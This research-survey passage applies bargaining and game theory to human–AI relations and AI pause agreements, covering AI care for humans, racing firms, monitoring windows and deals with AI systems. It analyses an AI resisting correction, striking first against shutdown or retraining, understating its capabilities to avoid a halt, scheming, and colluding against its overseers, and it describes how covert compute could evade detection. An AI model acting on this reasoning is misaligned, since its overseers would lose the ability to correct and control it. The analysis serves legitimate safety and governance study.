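The AI's dependence on humans and the damage they could do to it add up, so one can partly replace the other. Once the AI is fully independent, humans in the example would need to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output. If the damage they can do stays the same while that output grows tenfold, γ shrinks to a tenth of its earlier value. An AI that shares only because humans could hurt it would be better off without them, so Mohseni doesn't count that relationship as mutually beneficial.

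Humans may not get good terms even when such terms exist. A very strong bargainer would give them only enough to keep them working and to match their fallback. Mohseni computes a path where the AI becomes more independent and a tougher bargainer at the same time. On that path, terms that benefit both sides exist until θ reaches about two thirds, but humans fall below their old standard of living when θ is about one third.

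Competition among AI systems for human help would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ. Competition among humans lowers it, because groups that can supply the same input underbid each other until each gets only its fallback. Only a group that controls something the AI cannot obtain elsewhere has leverage. In another computed case, 5% of people control such an input, and they stay above their old standard of living until θ is 0.92, even if the AI does not care about them. By the time θ is 0.5, everyone else stays above theirs only if the AI cares about them a good deal. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. With the small group's bargaining power and losses, they would not need the AI to care about them at θ = 0.5 either. Control over chips may therefore give its holders leverage without protecting anyone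 else.

All this assumes that AI systems will become independent of people, which the model does not prove. People may keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how far AI systems still rely on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are. Horses and mules are one precedent for what happens when the need ends. Their number in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

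### How much the AI would have to care

When exchange no longer protects humans, they do as well as before only if the AI gives weight to their welfare. Mohseni writes α for that weight, so an AI with α = 0 pursues only its own goal and one with α = 1 pursues only human welfare. Suppose the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. Giving humans slightly more than x_h costs it κ per unit of resources in its own goal, and gains them u′, the extra welfare they get from a unit at that point. The AI gives them more only if αu′ > (1 − α)κ, so the care required is

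**α = κ / (κ + u′).**

In Mohseni's model, u′ is about 1.1 when human productivity has tripled. The required α is then 0.90 at a capability of 10, 0.989 at 100 and 0.999 at 1,000. Mohseni points out that these numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. Whatever the units, the required α still rises with capability, provided that the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to the value humans get from them.

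Care may also die out as developers copy and modify AI systems. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, one that leaves a third to humans will lose ground to one that leaves nothing, unless sanctions take at least a third of the second system's resources on average. Catching half of the systems that leave nothing and taking half of what they have would take away only a quarter of their resources on average. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, sanctions get weaker as uncaring systems spread. Monitors that at first caught every offender and took two thirds of its resources would no longer be able to stop offenders from spreading once they made up half of the population.

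### Stopping before the balance shifts

In the first test, the declining side could only fight or give way. Mohseni also considers a less violent option, in which humans halt AI development and keep the present agreement. They will do so if they expect the next agreement to be worse for them.

Halting development can waste a great deal. Suppose humans get 60 of 100 a year today. If development continues, the total will grow to 300, but by then the AI will be strong enough to concede only 40 to humans. Humans therefore halt development and keep the 60–40 split, although both sides would be better off if humans got 100 of the larger total and the AI got 200. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit now to the share humans would get later, they would halt only when no split of the larger total would make both sides better off.

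Care for humans can also solve the problem, but only if there is a great deal of it. In Mohseni's computed case, capability rises from 2 to 100, while the AI's later independence and bargaining power vary over a grid. The table gives the share of combinations in which humans halt even though both sides could do better by continuing.

| Weight the AI gives to human welfare (α) | Wasteful halts |
|---|---|
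| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

A moderately caring AI leads to more wasteful halts than an uncaring one because it gives humans such good terms in the first period that they have more to lose by going on. Humans always continue above a threshold of about 0.995. The percentages depend on the grid and are not forecasts, but they show why a generous agreement today can make people more reluctant to let the other side grow.

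Mohseni concludes that the best time to build a commitment device is while humans can still halt development, since any later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The device must also bind a party that may one day be smart enough to evade it. A halt triggered by measured capability rewards an AI for understating what it can do.

### Replies to Mohseni

Much of the pessimism comes from assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable. If an AI could get everything it wanted from limited resources, it would have little reason to deprive humans, and Mohseni accepts that near-perfect care would then be unnecessary. In a random sample of cases where the AI was largely independent and humans were in a weak position, the median α required was 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 when it did not.

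Mohseni adds that people may want to be able to correct an AI, as well as to live comfortably. Even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist correction that would interfere with them. Suppose people value control and consumption equally, and the AI is getting everything it wants. If full control gives people a 50% chance of correcting the AI, it needs an α of at least 0.5 to accept that control. If full control makes correction certain, it needs an α of at least two thirds. So the more effective the oversight, the more the AI must care about people to accept it. This matters more to a compromise over control than the argument about consumption does, because the parties are dividing the right to correct the AI.

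Others expect that, with growth, supporting humans will take only a small share of an AI's resources. Mohseni agrees that growth lowers the amount of care required. In the model, if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the formula gives an α of about 0.73, however capable the AI becomes. But people still need some land, food and energy, and an indifferent AI would not have a reason to provide them just because doing so takes few resources.

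Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that such an AI would probably leave humans alone. As humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful, much as few people today have any reason to act against hunter-gatherers. Mohseni grants that if the AI takes nothing humans have, their fallback remains what they had before AI, so they lose nothing. But Barnett's argument depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants land, energy and materials could leave people worse off by outbidding them, even if it isn't hostile.

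Barnett anticipates a version of this in which AI systems treat humans the way people treat wild animals when clearing forests. Barnett replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, because each expects newer systems to overtake it. This resembles a compromise between parties that take turns in power, except that humans would not get a turn. They would benefit only if AI systems could not easily limit those norms to protecting one another.

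Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, points out that a negotiated settlement can amount to extortion. An AI that could profit from a pandemic might accept payment not to start one, then come back and ask for more. As the AI came to have less to lose from the threatened conflict, humans would have to accept worse and worse terms. Barnett answers that even extortion would not leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new value, but acknowledges not having fully defended this claim. In Mohseni's model, however, a larger total does not protect people who would now do worse without a deal, unless they have some leverage over how it is divided or the AI cares about them.

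The remaining hope is that institutions will bind the stronger side. If AI remains a tool, the stronger side is the people who control it, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them. If AI systems act for themselves, law could protect humans, and legal rights for AI systems (discussed later) might give them reasons to trade. Mohseni replies that trade stops protecting humans once AI systems gain nothing from it, and that someone has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them.

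That reply may not hold if AI systems need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Excluding humans from its protection could then weaken the law for everyone, and in Mohseni's terms that loss would count as part of γ. Human rights would be safest where AI systems could not remove them without putting their own rights at risk. It is unclear whether the loss would exceed the share that humans need, and the loss would shrink if AI systems found a way to enforce agreements among themselves that left humans out.

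## Checking whether a breach would be noticed and answered in time

The tests so far take for granted that each side sees a breach and can still do something about it. That is hardest to assume of agreements to slow AI development, because a developer can work on a model for months before anyone outside sees it. These agreements are also where the theory is most exact. (The figures below come from the named papers or from putting numbers into their formulas, unless the text calls them invented. Some letters differ from those in the papers, so that g can go on meaning growth.)

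### When two firms can hold back

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety work advances at a fixed speed s < 1. When the leading firm is ahead of safety work, a disaster that would end both firms' profits has a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it has not happened yet. This rate may rise as the leader gets further ahead. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate b. Both firms discount the future at a continuous rate r, so a high r means a low δ.

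Suppose first that λ is the same at any distance above safety, and that both firms start exactly level with safety, each earning profit at a rate of 1. If they pace, both move at speed s. Their profits grow at the rate s(a − b) and they face no danger, so pacing is worth

1 / (r − s(a − b)).

If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate a − b, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so racing is worth

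1 / (r + λ − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

**λ ≥ (1 − s)(a − b).**

The right-hand side is the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's progress goes on eating into its profit. If it has a small lead, it can still keep the frontier at the safe level until its rival catches up, and so avoid λ for a while. That is worth doing against a rival that will always race only if

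**λ > (1 − s)a.**

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the safe level the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

Racing and pacing are both equilibria when the effective hazard lies between the two cutoffs. Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium below the lower cutoff, because a firm that races can guarantee itself the value of racing whatever its rival does. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would rather slow down even if its rival never does, so racing is not an equilibrium. These results assume that the firms' strategies depend only on the progress of each firm and of safety work.

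### A leader that will not slow down alone

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a is 2, b is 1 and r is 3. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The hazard rises with distance so that the effective hazard is 0.9. Racing is worth 1 / 2.9, or 0.345, and pacing is worth 1 / 2.5, or 0.4, so both firms would prefer to pace.

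Suppose one firm is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the speed of safety work, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader no longer has a reason to hold back, and both race. For the leader, the safe period is worth 0.1504 and the race that follows is worth 0.1892 today, for a total of 0.3396. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races from the start.

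Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by only 1.5%, so a little trust in the rival would change the leader's decision. If the rival paced after catching up, the leader's payoff from slowing down would be 0.370, and the leader would slow down if it thought the chance of this was at least 17%. In this region, the firms' problem is more one of coordination than of temptation, which fits what AI company leaders said in 2026 about being willing to slow down if their rivals did.

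People in a laboratory seem to respond more to their rivals than to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 172 pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, though. Each player's risk was also private, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a shared disaster.

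### What patience, safety work and danger do

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more patient firms, faster safety work and a more dangerous technology all favour pacing. The effect of danger is the simplest, because a higher hazard lowers the value of racing without changing the value of pacing.

A firm's patience affects the choice between pacing and racing only if the hazard grows during the race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate r appears in the values of both options and cancels out of the comparison. If the hazard rises with distance, it is highest late in the race, and a patient firm gives those later years more weight. The table applies this to the example, where the cutoffs stay at 0.5 and 1.0 whatever the discount rate.

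| Discount rate r | Constant hazard of 0.9 | Effective hazard when danger rises with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | both are equilibria | 0.33: racing only |
| 3 | both are equilibria | 0.90: both |
| 1.5 | both are equilibria | 1.26: pacing only |

Heavy discounting can therefore rule out pacing even though a firm gives up no immediate gain by pacing, because an impatient firm doesn't expect to be around, or to care, when the race becomes dangerous.

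Faster safety work makes racing safer, because the leader gets ahead of safety work more slowly, but it also lets pacing firms move faster, so they gain less by racing. In the example with rising danger, raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 halves the effective hazard to about 0.45. The upper cutoff falls further, from 1.0 to 0.4, so racing stops being an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is always at least as strong as the first, provided that danger does not rise ever more steeply with distance. But if danger rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety work comes to the firms' top speed.

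Firms that remember the past can use a grim trigger, with racing as the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never goes above the upper cutoff, this strategy sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. There is no separate threshold for patience because each firm sees the other's speed at once. The delay before a breach is answered, which is a year in the running example, is therefore zero.

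Below the lower cutoff, the trigger cannot deter a breach, because the punishment is worth more to the firms than the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that start level with safety will then race perpetually, whatever strategies they use, if r plus the effective hazard exceeds (a² + b²) / (a − b). In the example that figure is 5, so with an effective hazard of 0.3 the result covers firms with an r above 4.7. They do not rule out other arrangements for more patient firms. In the middle region, with a constant hazard, very patient firms can do better than pacing by taking turns at risky development. That compromise between the firms would not protect anyone else, because the firms in this model count only their own profits. A firm that also cared about the harm a disaster did to other people would find it easier to keep to pacing.

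### How long a breach can stay hidden

In practice, firms do not see each other's speed at once. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between when a firm develops a model and when it deploys it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead for L units of time before its rival punishes it by racing too, and the first firm keeps that lead afterwards.

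With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, secretly racing is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

Without a lag, this equals 0.345, the value of an open race. If the rival never found out, it would be 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the agreement holds only if L is at most about 0.61.

The firms' patience didn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard was constant, but it does affect the longest lag at which pacing holds. That lag is 0.98 at r = 2 and 0.44 at r = 4. If one unit of time is ten years, r = 3 is a discount factor of 0.74 a year, the hazard is about 9% a year, and the longest lag is about six years. If the technology, the danger and the firms' impatience all ran ten times as fast, the longest lag would be about seven months.

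The lag has a limit only when the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag because racing in secret is not worth the danger. Both firms may still race at any lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This may understate the case for disclosure, because in their model a hidden capability earns nothing until the firm deploys it, whereas a real developer could use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research. But the result uses a weak notion of equilibrium, which doesn't require every threat to be believable after every possible history. They do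 check that racing is a sensible response once a firm has seen its rival depart from pacing.

Discovery may also come at an unpredictable time. In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assumed that a firm can only stop for good, and that its rival learns of this after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, since neither can expect the other to notice its stop in time. When the hazard is constant and already high enough that both firms would like to stop together, the lowest rate of news at which stopping alone is worthwhile is

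ra / (λ − a + b).

In their example, a is 0.5, b is 0.25, λ is 1 and r is 0.1, which gives a required detection rate of 1/15, or an average delay of 15 units of time. The rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing before disaster occurs, but stopping is still worthwhile because the alternative is so bad. If firms discount twice as heavily, the required detection rate doubles.

Faster news can also do harm, because each firm may then wait to see whether the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show this by supposing that each firm may be a type that never stops. In their example, when the odds that a rival is willing to stop are 0.09 to 1, the firms can agree to stop simultaneously if news is slow. If the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and they race. Only when the delay is below about 0.56 units is a firm better off stopping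 first and letting the other follow. With these numbers, faster news does this harm only if each firm puts the chance that the other would ever stop at between about 7% and 12%. That is extreme distrust, so the example is a weak reason to keep monitoring slow.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs, and how much the parties will pay

Most governments could not count on a rival to reveal its own projects. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much monitoring two countries would need if they agreed to pause the development of more capable AI while continuing safety research. One country, the follower, is six months behind the leader. Gan counts a breach as successful if the follower secretly resumes development and overtakes the paused leader before anyone finds out. The response window is the time in which the leader can still prevent this by restarting development.

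Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for control over advanced AI, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then

- both keep the agreement: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- a successful secret advance (the temptation): 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
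- an open race (the fallback): 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the other side advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a country that was cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery throughout the window is e^(−mw). A cheat that escapes gets 3.2, and one that is caught gets 1.0, because the other side restarts. A country therefore complies if

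2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 / 2.2, and taking logarithms gives the lower limit on monitoring:

**m ≥ 0.383 / w.**

This is the test from the running example, gain / (gain + yearly loss), with the chance of catching the cheat in time replacing δ. The gain is 0.7 and the loss is 1.5, so that chance has to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

The upper limit comes from what monitoring costs. Gan sets this at 27m for each country, which each pays in advance. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so

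**m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.**

Both limits can be met only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If w is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to and the window were 12 months, a cheat would succeed about half of the time. To hold that chance to 10%, a government would have to spend 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Deterrence therefore offers much less protection against a rival that values victory more highly or thinks it won't be caught.

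In Gan's model, countries receive their payoffs at the end, so a late discovery hurts a cheat as much as an early one. If countries discounted the future, or if a catastrophe could happen before the discovery, being caught late would hurt the cheat less, and deterrence would need more monitoring.

The threat to restart must also be believable, as it is in the example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But Gan's simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%. At that risk the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If racing carries a 28% risk instead, the threat works from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries almost immediately stop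 being willing to pay for it. More danger always favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's, too much danger can leave a country unable to answer a breach, because the cheat wins control by advancing and the victim would only add to the risk by restarting.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had just stopped. This is twice its six-month lag because the follower slows down as it catches up. At first, 81% of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, but as the gap narrows there is less to pick up, and it has to rely on its own slower research.

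Computing power keeps growing during the pause, however. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A country that starts cheating two years into the pause has the same gap to close as on the first day, but four times the research capacity. Its rival therefore has less time to respond, even though neither side's AI has become more capable.

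| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race has a payoff of 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. The window shrinks to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and Gan finds that cooperation is supportable until then. A standard that was only strict enough at the start would fail much earlier. If the follower cheated at month 12 and the leader found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken it.

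This resembles the commitment problem between a rising and a declining power, except that nobody can see the shift by comparing the two sides' models. Growth can help an agreement when it increases what the parties share, but growth in the means of breaking the agreement only makes a breach quicker.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months and cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even on the first day. The date becomes month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months. Gan assumes a doubling time of six months, close to Emberson's estimate of seven for the world's AI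 chips.

Better terms can also make cooperation last longer. If both countries must also do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In the example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

Rivals that are closer to each other have less time to notice and answer a breach. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring, though one could at half that cost. Between countries with equal AI, a country that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts, so deterrence is possible only if a slight lead isn't enough to win. If winning takes as much progress as a country would make in the first 12 months of full-speed development, the agreement can last until month 12.4. The agreement can't start if six months'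 worth of progress is enough.

A very large gap may not help either, according to an older model in Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in 2022. In the model, a leading state shares some of its technology and a lagging state gives up research on the most dangerous kind. When the rewards for getting ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share. Sharing technology can work where payments would fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Gan's countries, by contrast, need a gap so that they have time to respond.

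Gan's dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the speeds of development largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The payoffs also stay fixed throughout the pause. Gan derives only the follower's window and sets the leader's at 12 months throughout. If the leader's chance to cheat also improved as computing power grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

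The assumption that being overtaken is decisive matters even more. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But even if the leader waits all 36 months before restarting, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The breach therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack or coerce the leader.

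### Whether inspectors could find a hidden project

Gan's formula requires a probability of detection, which nobody has measured, but research on verification gives some indication of what would be easy or hard to find.

Large data centres are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, using public sources, has located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This figure is not the probability of catching a cheat, because Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites. Governments with inspectors and intelligence services should find more, but a country that meant to cheat would avoid building such sites. Data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, which is much harder to spot at smaller sites.

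*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists further ways of searching, such as studying infrared satellite images, examining the records of companies that supply data centres, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. It warns that these methods would work poorly against well-guarded underwater sites and training spread over many small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out 28 mechanisms for agreements that also restrict research, including some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them only by informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

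No single detection method has to be very good. Deterrence in Gan's example needs a 32% chance of discovery within the window. Three methods, each with a hypothetical 12% chance, would together reach that figure if they failed independently. A country that hides a site well from satellites may also hide it well from informers, in which case combining the methods would help less.

Tracking chips looks more promising than searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends it because finding rogue data centres seems difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if no new chips can enter unmonitored channels, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. In Gan's model, the window shrinks because a secret project can draw on a growing stock of computing power. If every new chip went to a monitored site,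 the project would have only the chips hidden at the start, so growth in computing power would no longer shorten the time it needed to catch up. Better algorithms could still shorten that time, which restrictions on research would aim to prevent.

All these estimates may become less reliable as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that it may be very difficult to build verification that a highly capable AI adversary could not defeat. A pause in capabilities limits this danger among the parties that comply, but a cheating country would have better AI to help it hide the breach.

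### What repeated renewal might change

Gan's game covers a single review, at which the countries decide whether to continue. A country that cheats and isn't caught in time wins, and there is no later review at which the others could punish it. Real agreements often come up for renewal, and Gan suggests that this could make cooperation easier because each side would have more to lose.

An invented extension of the example shows when that is true. Suppose keeping the agreement now also lets the countries renew it, and renewal is worth an extra 0.5 to each today. Cooperation is then worth 3.0 instead of 2.5. The lower limit on monitoring falls to 0.095 / w, the upper limit rises to 0.074, and the critical window drops from 6.89 months to 1.3 months.

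But the gains from a successful breach may also last beyond the review. If they add more than about 1.1 to the 3.2 a successful cheat receives, the critical window is longer than it was without renewal. Whether the prospect of future dealings helps therefore depends on whether the breach can be reversed, as it did in the case where one side could seize an AI system permanently. A country that discounts heavily would give less weight to both the renewal and the lasting victory, so it would behave much as Gan's single review implies.

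Renewal with a shrinking window also has a foreseeable end, after which the countries will not be willing to pay for enough monitoring. A known last year would destroy the agreement in the running example from the start, but Gan's agreement doesn't unravel in this way. Each review before the end passes the test by itself, since a cheat may be caught and answered before the next one. The countries could therefore sign a pause knowing roughly when it would stop holding, and set a date before then to review its terms. (How to write such dates into an agreement is a matter for later.)

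## Making a deal with the AI system itself

Countries that agree to a pause know what sort of party they are dealing with. An AI system is a stranger sort, because the other side built it, owns it and can rewrite it. (The figures in the examples are again invented, except where they come from a named paper.)

### What an AI system needs to be a party

The tests so far require only that a party choose what serves its goals and respond when the payoffs change. It does not need to have experiences. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving AI systems some legal rights, and their argument does not depend on the systems having feelings. They point out that corporations already make contracts and own property.

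A party to a deal must also remain bound by it later. This is harder to ensure for a language model than for a company, because a model normally keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests putting a summary of the deal in later prompts or training the model on documents that describe it. Redwood also warns that a model may scheme in some settings and pursue only immediate reward in others, so the persona that negotiates a deal may not be the one that has to comply with it.

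An offer has predictable effects only if the model's preferences are reasonably consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models follow basic rules of rational choice, for example that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Models that don't reason before answering often broke these rules, while models that do broke them less often. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B valued imagined winnings almost exactly in proportion to their size, so its η, the rate at which extra resources lose value, was close to 0. But when a prompt gave models a mildly fearful persona, they never chose to gamble, so a few words can apparently change what a model will accept.

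### How patient models seem to be

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Psychologists summarise the answers in a number k. A reward of R that arrives in D days is worth

R / (1 + kD)

today, so a higher k means more impatience. People had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were three to eight times lower, or roughly 0.0016 to 0.0043. At those rates, 100 a year from now is worth about 17 today to a person and between 39 and 63 to a model.

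This formula discounts later years less steeply than the first, so treating the figures as yearly discount factors is too simple. Treated that way, even the models' figures fall short of the 0.714 that the equal split in the running example requires. To the most patient model, 100 is worth 63 if received after one year and 46 after two. It would keep the equal split if it expected to lose 20 a year for at least eight years after a breach. By the same arithmetic, a person with a k of 0.013 would need to expect that yearly loss for more than 100,000 years.

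People do keep agreements without expecting that, so the questionnaire can't be a good measure of how anyone treats a serious long-term commitment. It is even weaker evidence about a model, which isn't paid, has no use for money, and was probably trained on text about such questionnaires. A model might answer as a prudent saver would and still act quite differently when offered control over its own shutdown.

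The answers also depend on how the researcher asks. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made a smaller model less patient and a larger model more patient.

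Many models probably don't have a stable preference to measure. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In the key cases a deadline of one to five years applied, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, among them Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models reached this rate with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A measured k is therefore of little use for describing most of these models, though it may be more useful for the strongest.

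Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the small model's patience directly. They added a signal to its internal activity as it ran, which multiplied the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. If this works on larger models, a developer could set the discount factor of the party it is bargaining with, which no state or company can do to a rival.

### Whether models can sustain cooperation

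A patient party still has to work out that breaking an agreement today will hurt it later. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on language models in repeated games. Models sometimes learn to cooperate and return favours, but small changes to the prompt or the opponent can undo this. In simulated markets, they have also kept prices above the competitive level, so models can sustain an agreement that nobody enforces, including one that their overseers would not want.

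Kang studies agents that guess their opponent's strategy, favouring guesses that fit the moves so far, and then look for the plan that would do best against that strategy over the rest of the game. Kang proves that, under some technical assumptions, such agents eventually behave almost as they would in an equilibrium. Kang also compared this method with simpler ones in five repeated games played by the model Qwen 3.5-27B, and the results matched the theory.

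An agent that predicts only its opponent's next move does worse. In the running example, it would treat each year as the only one and break the agreement, however much it would value later years if it considered them. So before relying on a model's patience, an overseer would need to check that the model considers later rounds.

Kang's theorem doesn't promise cooperation, though. Breaking the agreement every year is also an equilibrium, and two careful reasoners can end up there.

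### Why the default is conflict

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that has goals that differ from its owner's and is strong enough to have some chance of winning a conflict. Each side can leave the other alone or attack. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
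| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 | 1,000 each |

This has the same structure as one year of the running example because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. But an attack here is meant to settle control for good, so the other side can't retaliate the next year.

The payoffs reflect current law, under which the AI is property. A company gains by replacing a model that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%, and the courts and police will back its right to do so. The company gets the benefit, while everyone who might come to the company's aid shares the risk of retaliation. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish it provides no further deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

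The numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. For example, if an attack by the AI would almost certainly fail, the AI would do better not to attack.

An obvious remedy is to protect the AI from the worst treatment, for instance by forbidding its owner to delete it or change its goals without the AI's consent. The owner could still make it work almost entirely on human goals. Salib and Goldstein suppose the payoffs would then be as follows.

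| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI doesn't attack** | 3,000 each | AI gets 1,500, humans get 3,500 |
| **AI attacks** | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 | 1,000 each |

Humans now exploit the AI, and the AI accepts this because a payoff of 1,500 is better than 1,000. This peace is odd because it depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it would do better by attacking.

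The deal is also fragile. The AI needs at least 1,000 to obey, and humans need at least 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Protection only moves value from humans to the AI, so the 5,000 that humans could have taken by attacking must cover both amounts. If it were less than 4,000, no level of protection would work.

Even when a deal would benefit both sides, humans' promise to protect the AI is hard to believe. Humans lose whatever the protections give the AI, so they always have a reason to withdraw them. If the AI expects humans to do so eventually, it has a reason to attack first. The promise would be even harder for humans to keep if they expected the AI to grow stronger, as it is for any side whose relative power is declining.

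### How small trades change the game

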